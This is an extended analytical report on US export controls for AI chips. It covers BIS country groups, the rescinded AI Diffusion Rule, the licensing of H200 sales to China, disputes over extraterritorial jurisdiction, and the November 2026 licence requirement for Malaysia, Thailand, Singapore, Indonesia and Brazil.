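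A company that wants to join the list of approved designers must apply to BIS. The agencies look at its ownership, compliance record and ability to prevent diversion, among other things. A company headquartered in China, or with its ultimate parent there, cannot qualify. A refusal does not create a new licence requirement or prevent BIS from granting a licence later.

"Authorized" was a more temporary status for designers that BIS had not yet approved. The designer had to have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in Country Groups A:1 or A:5, two lists of US partners. It could not have a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed destination. It also had to give the factory information about itself and its orders, which the factory reported to BIS every quarter with a form covering matters such as the designer's legitimacy.

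Until 13 April 2026, a designer that met these conditions did not have to apply for approval. After that date, the January 2025 rule limited authorised status to designers that had applied, and that status expired 180 days after they applied. Factories could keep serving trusted new designers for a while, but BIS would eventually have to decide whether to approve them.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reduced the other options for designers in places where AI chips need a licence. It said it did this so that the US government could oversee companies that use advanced factories in third countries. Morrison Foerster adds that the affected options depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. These options matter to designers that are neither approved nor authorised, which might previously have relied on a transistor count.

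Israel is the clearest example of an affected US partner. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chip designers headquartered there cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. They were also outside the authorised category under the January 2025 rule, so the disruption probably comes from losing the transistor-count options.

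A start-up in Tel Aviv might design a small camera chip and order it from TSMC. If BIS has not approved the start-up and no attestation is available to it, TSMC would need a licence to send it the chips, even if they had nothing to do with AI. The start-up could avoid the licence requirement by getting approval, but it would have to wait for US agencies to decide.

### Can a chip carry US jurisdiction with it?

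Foreign governments have long disputed the idea that US law can follow goods into other countries. As applied to the example order, their argument would be:

1. A state can regulate conduct abroad only if international law recognises a sufficient link, normally territory or the nationality of the people involved.
2. Goods and technology have no nationality, so American origin is not a sufficient link once they are abroad.
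3. The server maker in Taiwan, the buyer in Singapore and the data-centre operator in Malaysia are not American, and they act outside the United States.
4. The United States therefore has no right under international law to require licences from them.

European governments made much the same argument in 1982. After Poland's government imposed martial law, President Reagan restricted exports of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. In June 1982 the United States extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies making equipment under American licences. The US claim over the licensees rested on the technology they used, much as it does with chip factories today.

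The European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality and that their presence abroad gives the United States no authority over whoever controls them. Britain and France ordered companies to honour their Soviet contracts. After Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, shipped compressors in August, the US government cut it off from American goods and technology.

In September, a Dutch court ordered Sensor Nederland, another American-owned company, to deliver equipment that the United States had forbidden it to supply. The court did not accept that American ownership made Sensor an American company, or that US security interests justified the ban. Reagan lifted the restrictions in November after talks with the allies, so no international court settled the matter.

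Premise 3 is true of the companies in the example. TSMC's factory in Arizona gives the United States ways to put pressure on the company, but it does not make TSMC's Taiwanese factories American territory.

Premise 2 is also hard to deny. International law gives ships and aircraft a nationality through registration, but it has no equivalent for chips. Customs officials assign goods a country of origin, mainly to apply tariffs and trade rules, and this does not give that country authority over every later owner.

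State practice might one day change this. In October 2025 China announced licence requirements for foreign-made goods containing at least 0.1% of certain Chinese rare-earth materials by value, and for some goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology. It suspended them the following month. This suggests that other governments find the American method attractive, but two rival powers using it against each other is weak evidence that the rest of the world accepts it as law.

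The United States has its best reply to premise 1. Jurisdiction normally rests on territory or nationality, but international law also recognises a "protective" ground for foreign conduct that threatens a state's security, typically espionage or counterfeiting its currency. The chip rules come closer to this ground than the pipeline controls did because of BIS's concern about weapons and cyber-espionage.

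How well the security argument fits depends on the transaction. It fits a large cluster training models for a Chinese military supplier much better than a server for a Malaysian hospital, yet the destination test can require a licence for both. BIS has partly recognised this difference by exempting computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, from its new data-centre control.

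The United States also replies that companies accept US conditions when they accept US technology. BIS (2026) described the November rule as preventing circumvention of existing restrictions on "sensitive American technology". In 1982 the United States pointed out that some European manufacturers had agreed in their licence contracts to follow US export rules. The Europeans replied that a private contract could not give a government public authority over a foreign company.

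Even so, the point about conditions is partly persuasive for TSMC, which buys American machines knowing that export rules apply to what it makes with them, and could in principle buy fewer. But a company that buys used servers in Malaysia may never have dealt with an American supplier or agreed to any conditions. Suppliers must now warn such a company about the rule, but receiving a warning doesn't mean the company has consented.

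It is hardest to show that a buyer consented to US rules when the buyer took delivery before those rules changed. In 2024 an independent Malaysian data centre could buy a Taiwanese-made H200 that was not subject to the EAR under the advanced computing rule. No condition on renting out computing power existed then, so the data centre could not have accepted one. But the November 2026 rule requires data centres that already supply significant computing power to restricted companies to get a licence within 90 days if they want to continue.

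The United States has a stronger legal position when it controls its own exports. It can refuse to sell chipmaking machines to a Taiwanese factory without claiming authority over anyone in Taiwan, and the factory may comply simply to keep its supplies, whether or not it has a legal duty to obey. This explains why the weakness of the American claim in international law has mattered less in practice than the Europeans' argument would suggest.

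BIS sometimes avoids the conflict by relying on an ally's law. For certain chipmaking equipment, it does not apply its zero de minimis rule if the country that first exports the equipment also controls it. Japan added such equipment to its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024. The Japanese or Dutch government then regulates a company on its own territory, which raises none of the objections from 1982.

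On balance, the argument succeeds against the broadest American claim, that the US may regulate anyone who handles a chip solely because it was made with US technology. It does not rule out every licence requirement for foreign companies, because security concerns can justify some of them. It is most persuasive when applied to an independent buyer that acquired its chips before the current rules and has no other connection with the United States.

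In an American court, a foreign company would probably do better to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers under ECRA. The statute expressly covers reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction. WilmerHale is less certain that the statute covers a foreign company providing remote computing power, because BIS had previously advised that this service was not subject to the EAR.

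Under section 734.1, following the EAR also does not excuse a company from obeying the law where it operates. If Malaysia ordered a data centre to honour a contract that BIS had told it to stop performing, the operator would have to disobey one of the two governments, as Dresser France had to in August 1982.

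## Why shipments to China needed a licence and shipments to Singapore or Thailand did not

Between October 2022 and 18 November 2026, whether a covered chip needed a licence depended mainly on where it was going. A seller could send 1,000 H200s to an independent data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but needed one to send them to Shanghai. For most of that period, BIS reviewed applications for such shipments to China with a presumption of denial.

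### How BIS groups countries

BIS sorts countries into lettered and numbered groups, which it uses throughout the EAR. A country can belong to several at once. Five groups matter for AI chips:

- D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns. It still looks a good deal like a Cold War map, with China, Russia, Vietnam, Laos, Mongolia and several former Soviet republics.
- D:4 lists countries that raise concerns about missile technology, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and Pakistan.
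- D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo. The State Department decides who is under embargo, and its list prevails if the two differ.
- A:5 lists close partners such as Japan, Germany and South Korea, which can receive many controlled goods under a License Exception called Strategic Trade Authorization.
- A:6 lists partners that qualify for a narrower version of that exception, including Singapore, Taiwan and Israel.

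From 17 November 2023, BIS required a licence for covered chips going to any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6. Israel is in D:4 but also in A:6, so chips could go there without a licence.

| Country | Relevant groups | Licence needed because of the destination, 17 November 2023 to 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | D:1, D:4, D:5 | Yes |
| Vietnam | D:1 | Yes |
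| United Arab Emirates | D:4 until July 2026, then A:5 | Yes, except for approved recipients from July 2026 |
| Israel | D:4, A:6 | No |
| Singapore | A:6 | No |
| Thailand, Malaysia | None | No |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, in its August 2026 text, lists Thailand and Malaysia only in Group B, which covers most of the world and which the chip rules did not use.

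Countries can move between groups for reasons unrelated to chips. BIS removed Cambodia from D:5 on 3 February 2026 after the State Department lifted its arms embargo on the country, according to Mondaq's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues Final Rule Removing Cambodia*. Cambodia remained in D:1, so chips sent there still needed a licence. But Cambodian companies were no longer among the restricted companies whose purchases BIS controls worldwide.

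In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from D:3, the group for chemical and biological weapons concerns, and from D:4, and added it to A:5. The agency's press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, cites the country's defence partnership with the United States, including its support for the US military operation Epic Fury.

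Under the usual formula, moving the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips. BIS kept the requirement by naming the UAE in the regulation itself, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists the recipients that BIS then exempted, which include UAE government agencies, eight American companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Emirati AI company G42. G42's approval lasts 270 days, after which it must become a "U.S. company" or apply to stay on the list.

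### From China to more than 40 countries

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips going to China, including Hong Kong, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Macau in January 2023. BIS wanted to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance without harming American technological leadership or ordinary trade more than necessary. A chip dealer in Dubai or Hanoi could still buy any number of A100s without a licence, provided it did not send them on to China.

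Nvidia told investors in August 2023 that the US government now required a licence for some of its A100 and H100 sales outside China, including to some countries in the Middle East. In October BIS replaced "China and Macau" in the regulation with the D:1, D:4 and D:5 formula, which covered more than 40 countries.

BIS gave a different reason for each part of the list. Countries in D:5 are under an arms embargo, and it would be inconsistent to deny a government American weapons but sell it the means to design its own. BIS was especially worried about military uses of AI, such as unmanned combat systems, target recognition and hypersonic missile guidance. These concerns were mainly about China, but BIS could use the existing embargo list to identify other governments they might apply to.

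BIS required licences for the remaining countries mainly because of diversion. Published reports had described Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centres outside China. BIS wanted to obstruct these channels, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC". It expected most buyers in these countries to be legitimate, so it presumed approval for them. A licence application from Vietnam mainly let BIS examine the buyer before the chips left.

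BIS also issued a temporary general licence, set to expire at the end of 2025, for companies that only handled chips in the listed countries. It allowed foreign-owned factories there to keep assembling, testing and distributing covered products if the final user was outside the listed countries and was not a restricted company. A Taiwanese manufacturer could therefore build servers in Vietnam for a customer in Germany without applying for a licence each time.

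From November 2023, American exporters also had to put the classification of a covered chip or server on the commercial invoice, even when the buyer was in a country that was not on the list. A dealer in Bangkok could receive the goods without a licence, but the code on the invoice made it harder for the dealer to claim later that it had not known the goods were controlled.

### Why Singapore and Thailand stayed off the list

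BIS explained in 2023 why it was adding countries, but not why it was leaving out Singapore, Thailand or Malaysia. The simplest explanation is that it used lists it already had. None of the three was under an arms embargo or in D:1 or D:4. Singapore also belonged to A:6, so it would have been exempt even if BIS had put it in D:1.

Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia had ties to the United States that made it harder to justify treating them with suspicion. Thailand is a US treaty ally, and Singapore hosts American ships and aircraft. Malaysia is non-aligned, but much of the American chip industry's packaging and testing takes place there.

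A lot of money was also involved. Nvidia reported that customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for about 18% of its revenue in the year to January 2025, although it shipped less than 2% there. Many companies use Singapore as an invoicing centre for goods that go elsewhere. Licensing by invoice address would have held up a large part of Nvidia's trade, most of which licensing by destination did not cover. BIS had already acknowledged, in response to comments on the 2022 rule, that controls imposed by the United States alone risked putting American products at a disadvantage.

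Finally, BIS thought it could deal with the main risk through the ownership test, which it added in the same 2023 rule. It said the test would stop Chinese companies from setting up data centres abroad to train their models. Requiring a licence for every shipment to Thailand therefore seemed unnecessary, because the sales BIS most wanted to stop already needed one.

That reasoning depended on the Chinese company being the buyer. If an independent Malaysian company bought the chips and rented them to a Chinese developer, neither the destination test nor the ownership test applied. BIS was aware of this problem in 2023, when it asked cloud companies to comment on possible rules for checking their customers.

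The borrowed lists were also a poor guide to the risk of diversion. Shipping even one server to Mongolia or Georgia required a licence, but shipping one to Malaysia, which was building some of Asia's largest data-centre complexes, did not. D:1 and D:4 reflect old worries about communist governments and missile programmes, and a country that raises neither worry can still be a convenient place for a Chinese company to obtain chips.

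### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS tried to solve this problem in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, by abandoning the lists and applying controls worldwide. It did this through the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) called it "an ambitious framework", and it went well beyond BIS's earlier chip controls.

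The rule required a licence for the most powerful covered chips, those in 3A090.a, and for servers containing them, wherever they went. Exceptions then removed much of this requirement for some countries and a little of it for most others. Lawyers and journalists described the result as three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Terms for data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan | Companies based in these countries could receive chips under a licence exception, with no national cap |
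| Second | Most of the world, including Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Vietnam, the UAE, Israel and Poland | A licence, with a cap on the total going to each country, apart from small orders |
| Third | Countries in D:5, and Macau | A licence, with a presumption of denial |

The cap for a second-tier country was 790 million TPP over the three years from 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. Thailand's ordinary cap would therefore have filled about half of the Memphis data centre where xAI installed about 100,000 H100s in 2024. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached its cap and refuse them after that. The White House said that a government could double its cap by reaching a security agreement with the United States.

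Small orders did not count towards the cap. Under the exception for low processing performance, a buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence. BIS meant the exception for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. The 1,000 H200s in the example order come to 15.8 million TPP, so the Singapore company could have received them in Malaysia under this exception if it had bought little else that year. Since November 2026 the same order has needed a licence, so the earlier rule, which BIS abandoned as too burdensome, was more generous to small buyers in Malaysia.

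Large operators could apply for a different status, "validated end user", which required them to meet security and reporting conditions. An American cloud company with this status could build data centres in second-tier countries without a licence for each shipment. But it had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and at least three quarters in first-tier countries, with no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. Companies based in second-tier countries could apply for a national version, with a limit that rose to roughly 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027. Companies had an extra 245 days to meet some of the security conditions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources* page.

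The rule was meant to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and a small group of allies, as well as to stop chips from reaching China. If BIS had only wanted to prevent diversion, it would have had little reason to make Microsoft keep half its capacity in the United States.

Singapore lost the most under the Diffusion Rule. As a member of A:6, it had ranked above Thailand and Malaysia in the country groups, but the rule put all three in the second tier. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were also in that tier, including Poland and Portugal, which belong to both NATO and A:5. It is hard to find a security reason for letting Spain buy without limit while capping Portugal's purchases.

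### Why BIS did not enforce it

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule (Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, 2025). On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Its main reasons were that the rule would have stifled American innovation by burdening companies with new requirements, and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

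The diplomatic complaint was fair, given how the rule treated Poland, Portugal and Singapore. The complaint about burdens was also reasonable, since companies would have had to track their purchases against an annual limit, and their suppliers would have had to track national caps they could not see. But neither complaint addressed the reason for the rule, which was that chips could reach Chinese users through countries where BIS required no licence. The announcement left those countries' treatment under the 2023 rule unchanged.

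BIS promised a replacement but gave no date, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a narrower rule, which would have required licences for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand in order to curb suspected smuggling through the two countries. The draft exempted chip packaging and would have let companies based in the United States and several dozen friendly countries keep shipping there without a licence for a few months. Ten days after the report, Malaysia began requiring its own permits for exports and transshipments of American AI chips.

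BIS never issued that draft, and neither country joined the licence list until November 2026.

In the meantime, the published regulation still required a licence for an H200 going to Thailand, but BIS had said publicly that it would act as though the 2023 requirements applied. BIS repeated this in the introduction to the UAE rule of July 2026, according to Mondaq. The November 2026 rule then said that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA reports. Shipping an H200 to Thailand without a licence therefore carried little practical risk.

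### A licence requirement is not a ban

Results varied widely for the countries that did need licences. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the US government was delaying large sales to the Middle East while it reviewed the security risks, even though BIS's stated policy was to presume approval. The stated policy was the same the next year, but the Trump administration wanted deals with the Gulf states. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are far more powerful than the H200.

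US policy on the H20 changed more abruptly in 2025. The letter that Nvidia received in April effectively banned sales to China because BIS was not granting licences for them. In July, American officials told Nvidia that they would approve licences, according to *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025). By then the state of trade talks with China had changed, though the chip and the licence requirement had not. In those talks, the United States wanted more exports of rare-earth minerals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 restrictions as "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", although officials had earlier insisted that the restrictions were not up for discussion.

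In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. This is difficult to reconcile with BIS's account of the controls, because if the H20 posed a serious military risk in April, neither rare earths nor a share of the revenue seems to have made it safer in August. A government may reasonably accept some risk in return for something it needs, but it is then weighing security against other interests, and foreign companies cannot predict the result from the security rules.

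### The January 2026 policy for the H200

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Qualifies for case-by-case review? |
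|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | About 8,000 | No |

The MI325X comes so close to the TPP limit that BIS probably set the limit with that chip in mind. BIS also restricted the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. A manufacturer therefore can't design a new chip to fit just under the limits, as Nvidia had done with the H20.

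Several of the conditions protect American customers rather than national security in the narrow sense. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay orders from customers in the United States or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them. Congress had considered a similar idea in the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips. Nvidia opposed it, and lawmakers left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*. A month later, BIS made part of the idea a condition of selling to China.

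The 50% limit on volume is looser than it appears because the detailed conditions have BIS compare the computing power going to China with everything the exporter has shipped to American customers since the product went on sale. The H200 had been on sale since 2024, so Nvidia could count well over a year of American sales before its first shipment under the policy. If it had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to send half a million to China at once.

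Other conditions concern what happens in China. The chips must not be for a military user, and military users must not have remote access to them. A recipient that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement to share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application. The exporter must also describe the site's physical security.

These conditions would be demanding even in a country where American officials could inspect freely. In China they cannot, so BIS depends heavily on what the exporter and its customer certify. The agency says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant facts, but testing a sample of H200s in a US laboratory is much easier than finding out who used the chips in China a year later.

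### The 25% payment

The rule contains nothing about a payment, although Trump had said that the US government would receive 25% of the sales. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* describes the payment as up to 25% of revenue. BIS could not easily have written this into a licence, because ECRA forbids it to charge a fee for handling an application and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

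The government seems to have found a way round this by taxing the chips as imports. On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips that includes the H200, with exemptions for chips that stay in the United States for uses such as data centres. An H200 made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer first goes to the United States, where it incurs the tariff and undergoes laboratory testing, and then goes on to China. That would explain why BIS limited the new policy to exports from the United States, since sending the chip through an American port rather than directly from Taiwan makes no difference to security as long as it is tested first.

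### What BIS approved and what arrived

The most detailed figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees BIS and published them in November 2026. The committee said the Commerce Department approved 879,000 H200 and MI325X chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists the numbers for four buyers: 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

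BIS therefore approved about 26% of the chips requested. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved total. Former US official Chris McGuire questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious national security review. A company on the Pentagon's list is not automatically a military end user under the EAR, so the approvals did not necessarily break BIS's own conditions, but they do suggest that BIS read those conditions narrowly.

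Even if all 879,000 chips had been H200s, the less powerful of the two by TPP, their combined TPP would have been 13.9 billion. That is more than 17 times the ordinary three-year cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for Thailand.

Far fewer chips seem to have reached China. By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. Nvidia has since said that it no longer ships H200s to China. The committee did not publish a figure for total deliveries with its disclosure, so the 879,000 should not be read as an estimate of the chips in Chinese data centres.

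US policy was only part of the reason for the gap, because the Chinese government could still block chips that the US had licensed for sale. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had been told to keep H200s out, at a time when Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

### Licensing China while tightening elsewhere

Members of both parties in Congress objected to the H200 policy. Lokmat Times' *Trump’s chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry* (2025) reports that eight Democratic senators called it "a colossal economic and national security failure" and pointed out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had named the shortage of advanced American chips as its biggest obstacle. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to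 The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict such exports, Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports.

A company in Malaysia or Thailand could object to the policy for a different reason. BIS requires licences in third countries mainly because chips sold there might end up serving Chinese companies. If BIS is willing to let the same model of chip go to Tencent in Shenzhen, it is hard to explain why an independent Malaysian company's order is an unacceptable risk.

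David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that selling more American chips to China would strengthen American technological leadership. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that the controls had helped Huawei become Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. On this view, a licensed sale is better than a smuggled one because, under a licence, BIS knows who the buyer is, can limit the quantity and can refuse the next application.

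John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, disputed the premise about Huawei. In a letter reported in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he argued that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next chip would be worse if it had to rely on Chinese factories. He also argued that total computing power mattered more than the performance of each chip. If he is right, limiting TPP per chip does little to contain the risk, because a buyer with a large enough licence can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

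Visibility is a good reason to treat a licensed sale differently from smuggling, but a weaker reason for how BIS treats Chinese companies abroad. From January 2026, BIS would consider a Tencent order of H200s for Shenzhen case by case, but an order for Tencent's own data centre in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial. American officials would have a better chance of checking on the chips in Singapore, where the government cooperates with the United States, than in Shenzhen. If BIS cares about oversight, it should apply the stricter policy to the Shenzhen order.

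The objection is much weaker for newer chips. BIS still presumes that it will deny licences to send the B200 to China, so a Chinese company that gets a B200 through Malaysia has a chip it could not expect to buy at home. The third-country controls therefore make sense for the B200 and its successors. For the H200, BIS would need to explain why it trusts a condition in a Chinese buyer's licence more than the same condition in a Malaysian buyer's licence.

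## The licence requirement for five more countries since November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence to send covered AI chips and servers, and related software and technology, to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. The requirement comes from a rule issued that month, which amended section 742.6 of the EAR. The main exclusion is for buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent. An earlier draft from July 2025, which BIS did not issue, would have covered only Malaysia and Thailand.

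The amendment also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. BIS restored the 2023 formula, which is based on Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added the five countries by name because the formula did not cover them.

### Which movements need a licence

The requirement covers movements to and within the five countries, so it also applies to resales and to transfers between neighbouring sites. In these examples, none of the companies involved is American or Chinese:

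| What happens to a server with H200s | Licence needed under the five-country requirement? |
|---|---|
| A manufacturer ships it from Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia | Yes |
| A company moves it from its site in Singapore to its own site in Malaysia | Yes, as a reexport |
| One operator in Jakarta sells it to another | Yes, as an in-country transfer |
| A Thai company sells it to a buyer in Germany | No, because Germany is not listed |
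| A Brazilian operator that bought it in 2025 keeps using it as before | No |

The licence requirement for transfers within a country affects anyone who counts on reselling servers. A lender that repossesses a bankrupt operator's H200s in Malaysia would need a licence to sell them to another Malaysian company, but not to sell them to an American-owned one.

BIS repealed the exception for low processing performance, the most generous option small buyers had on paper, along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule's tiers. A university in Bandung that wants one H200 now has to wait for a licence. Most other License Exceptions are also unavailable, according to the National Law Review. One exception that remains, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, matters particularly in Malaysia because the country has a large chip packaging and testing industry.

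### The 30 days and the 90 days

The five-country requirement took effect on publication, contrary to some press reports that companies had 90 days before the new rules applied. The comment period doesn't delay the requirement, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

The 90-day period applies to data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to restricted companies before the rule came out. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a data centre that wants to continue must obtain a licence within that time or "face future export restrictions". The deadline is 17 February 2027, and applying by then is not enough.

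Goods in transit have a shorter grace period. A shipment that was already on its way on 19 November and had not needed a licence before can proceed without one if it is completed by 19 December, 30 days after publication. A&O Shearman says a shipment travelling under a License Exception can also continue on those terms. A server that left Taiwan on 17 November and reached Malaysia in early December would qualify, but an identical one still in the factory on 19 November would not, even if the customer had paid for it.

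### How BIS reviews applications

BIS reviews applications for the five countries case by case. It considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the destination country's export controls work, and how far its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The last two factors depend on the government, so a Malaysian operator can't change them by improving its own security and customer checks.

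The stated policy is less favourable than the one for many countries already on the list:

| Destination, for an H200 sold to a company that is not a restricted company | Stated review policy since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia or Vietnam | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates, if BIS has not exempted the recipient | Presumption of approval |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | Case by case |

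An application from Singapore therefore faces a less favourable review standard than one from Vietnam, which BIS lists as a national security concern. The Singapore application is nominally held to the same standard as one to export an H200 from the United States to China, although the Chinese application carries many more conditions. The nominal standard is a poor predictor of the outcome. For example, large orders from the Gulf states were delayed in 2024.

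### What the rule changes for the United Arab Emirates

Chips going to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have needed a licence since November 2023, so Holland & Knight is misleading when it describes the November 2026 rule as imposing a new licence requirement there, with an exception for preapproved companies. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists the UAE among the countries under a presumption of approval.

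The November rule continues the July 2026 arrangement, under which BIS kept the licence requirement but exempted approved recipients. A&O Shearman explains that a licence is needed for the UAE only where the July rule would have required one. The UAE is not one of the five added countries, and BIS's summary does not list it among the destinations with a higher risk of diversion. Holland & Knight may mean that the UAE needed its own wording once the worldwide requirement ended.

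### How BIS can add more countries

The Secretary of Commerce can designate further countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, neither of whom has a veto. The new power lets the Commerce Department extend the licence requirement to a country for AI chips alone, without moving it between country groups.

BIS has also said that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. In response, it might consider measures such as new licence requirements, a lower status in the US export control system and import restrictions. Governments outside the five therefore have a reason to police their own chip trade before BIS acts. The threat also extends beyond chips, because import restrictions would affect exporters of goods such as furniture or clothing.

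### What "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" means

Diversion is the movement of goods to a user, place or purpose that the exporter's authorisation does not allow, such as secretly reselling Malaysian servers to a buyer in Shenzhen. BIS says in its summary that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but later in the same document it calls the risk "unacceptable". These are different tests, because a country with many data centres could easily have a higher-than-normal risk that was still acceptable given how much lawful business it did.

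A&O Shearman links the choice of countries to concern that chips are reaching China and other destinations without the required authorisation. The evidence for this concern is stronger for some of the countries than for others. On 23 November 2026, four days after the rule took effect, BIS filed an order adding seven companies to the Entity List over the risk of diverting advanced computing products. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* places three of them in Malaysia, three in Singapore, one in Thailand and none in Indonesia or Brazil.

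The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. This estimate supports the claim that smuggling is a serious problem, but the range is too wide to be used to rank countries by risk.

The best-known case in Indonesia involves renting rather than diversion. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which a Shanghai company would use remotely. The chips stayed in Indonesia, and the arrangement was apparently lawful.

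Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain, because it is far from China and had no smuggling case as prominent as those in Southeast Asia. One possible reason is growing Chinese investment there. In December 2025, TikTok announced a data-centre project in the state of Ceará that it valued at more than 200 billion reais (about $37 billion). Earlier, ByteDance, then TikTok's parent, had planned a $2.1 billion AI hub in Malaysia, and TikTok had announced $8.8 billion of spending in Thailand. BIS's concern may therefore extend beyond diversion to where Chinese companies want computing power.

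### Why other large importers are not on the list

Omitting Japan and South Korea is easier to defend because both have long-established export controls and close security ties with the United States. Chinese companies can still rent chips there, and the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent was using Nvidia chips in Osaka through a Japanese company. But BIS can address such rentals with the separate control on data centres, which applies in every country, without requiring a licence for each shipment to Japan.

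India's omission is harder to explain. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had imported servers from Malaysia and sent about $300 million worth to Russia, many of them Dell machines designed to hold AI processors. The case supports listing Malaysia, but India was the last stop before Russia, which is under embargo. BIS could have named India despite its membership of A:5, since the regulation names the UAE, which is also in A:5.

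Differences in export control law may partly explain the choice of countries. Japan, South Korea and India take part in the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 governments coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, but none of the five countries does. Membership can't be the whole test, though. Singapore has had its own strategic goods law since 2002, and its customs service has more experience checking transit cargo than those of most Wassenaar members. The Philippines is also outside the arrangement, but BIS did not add it.

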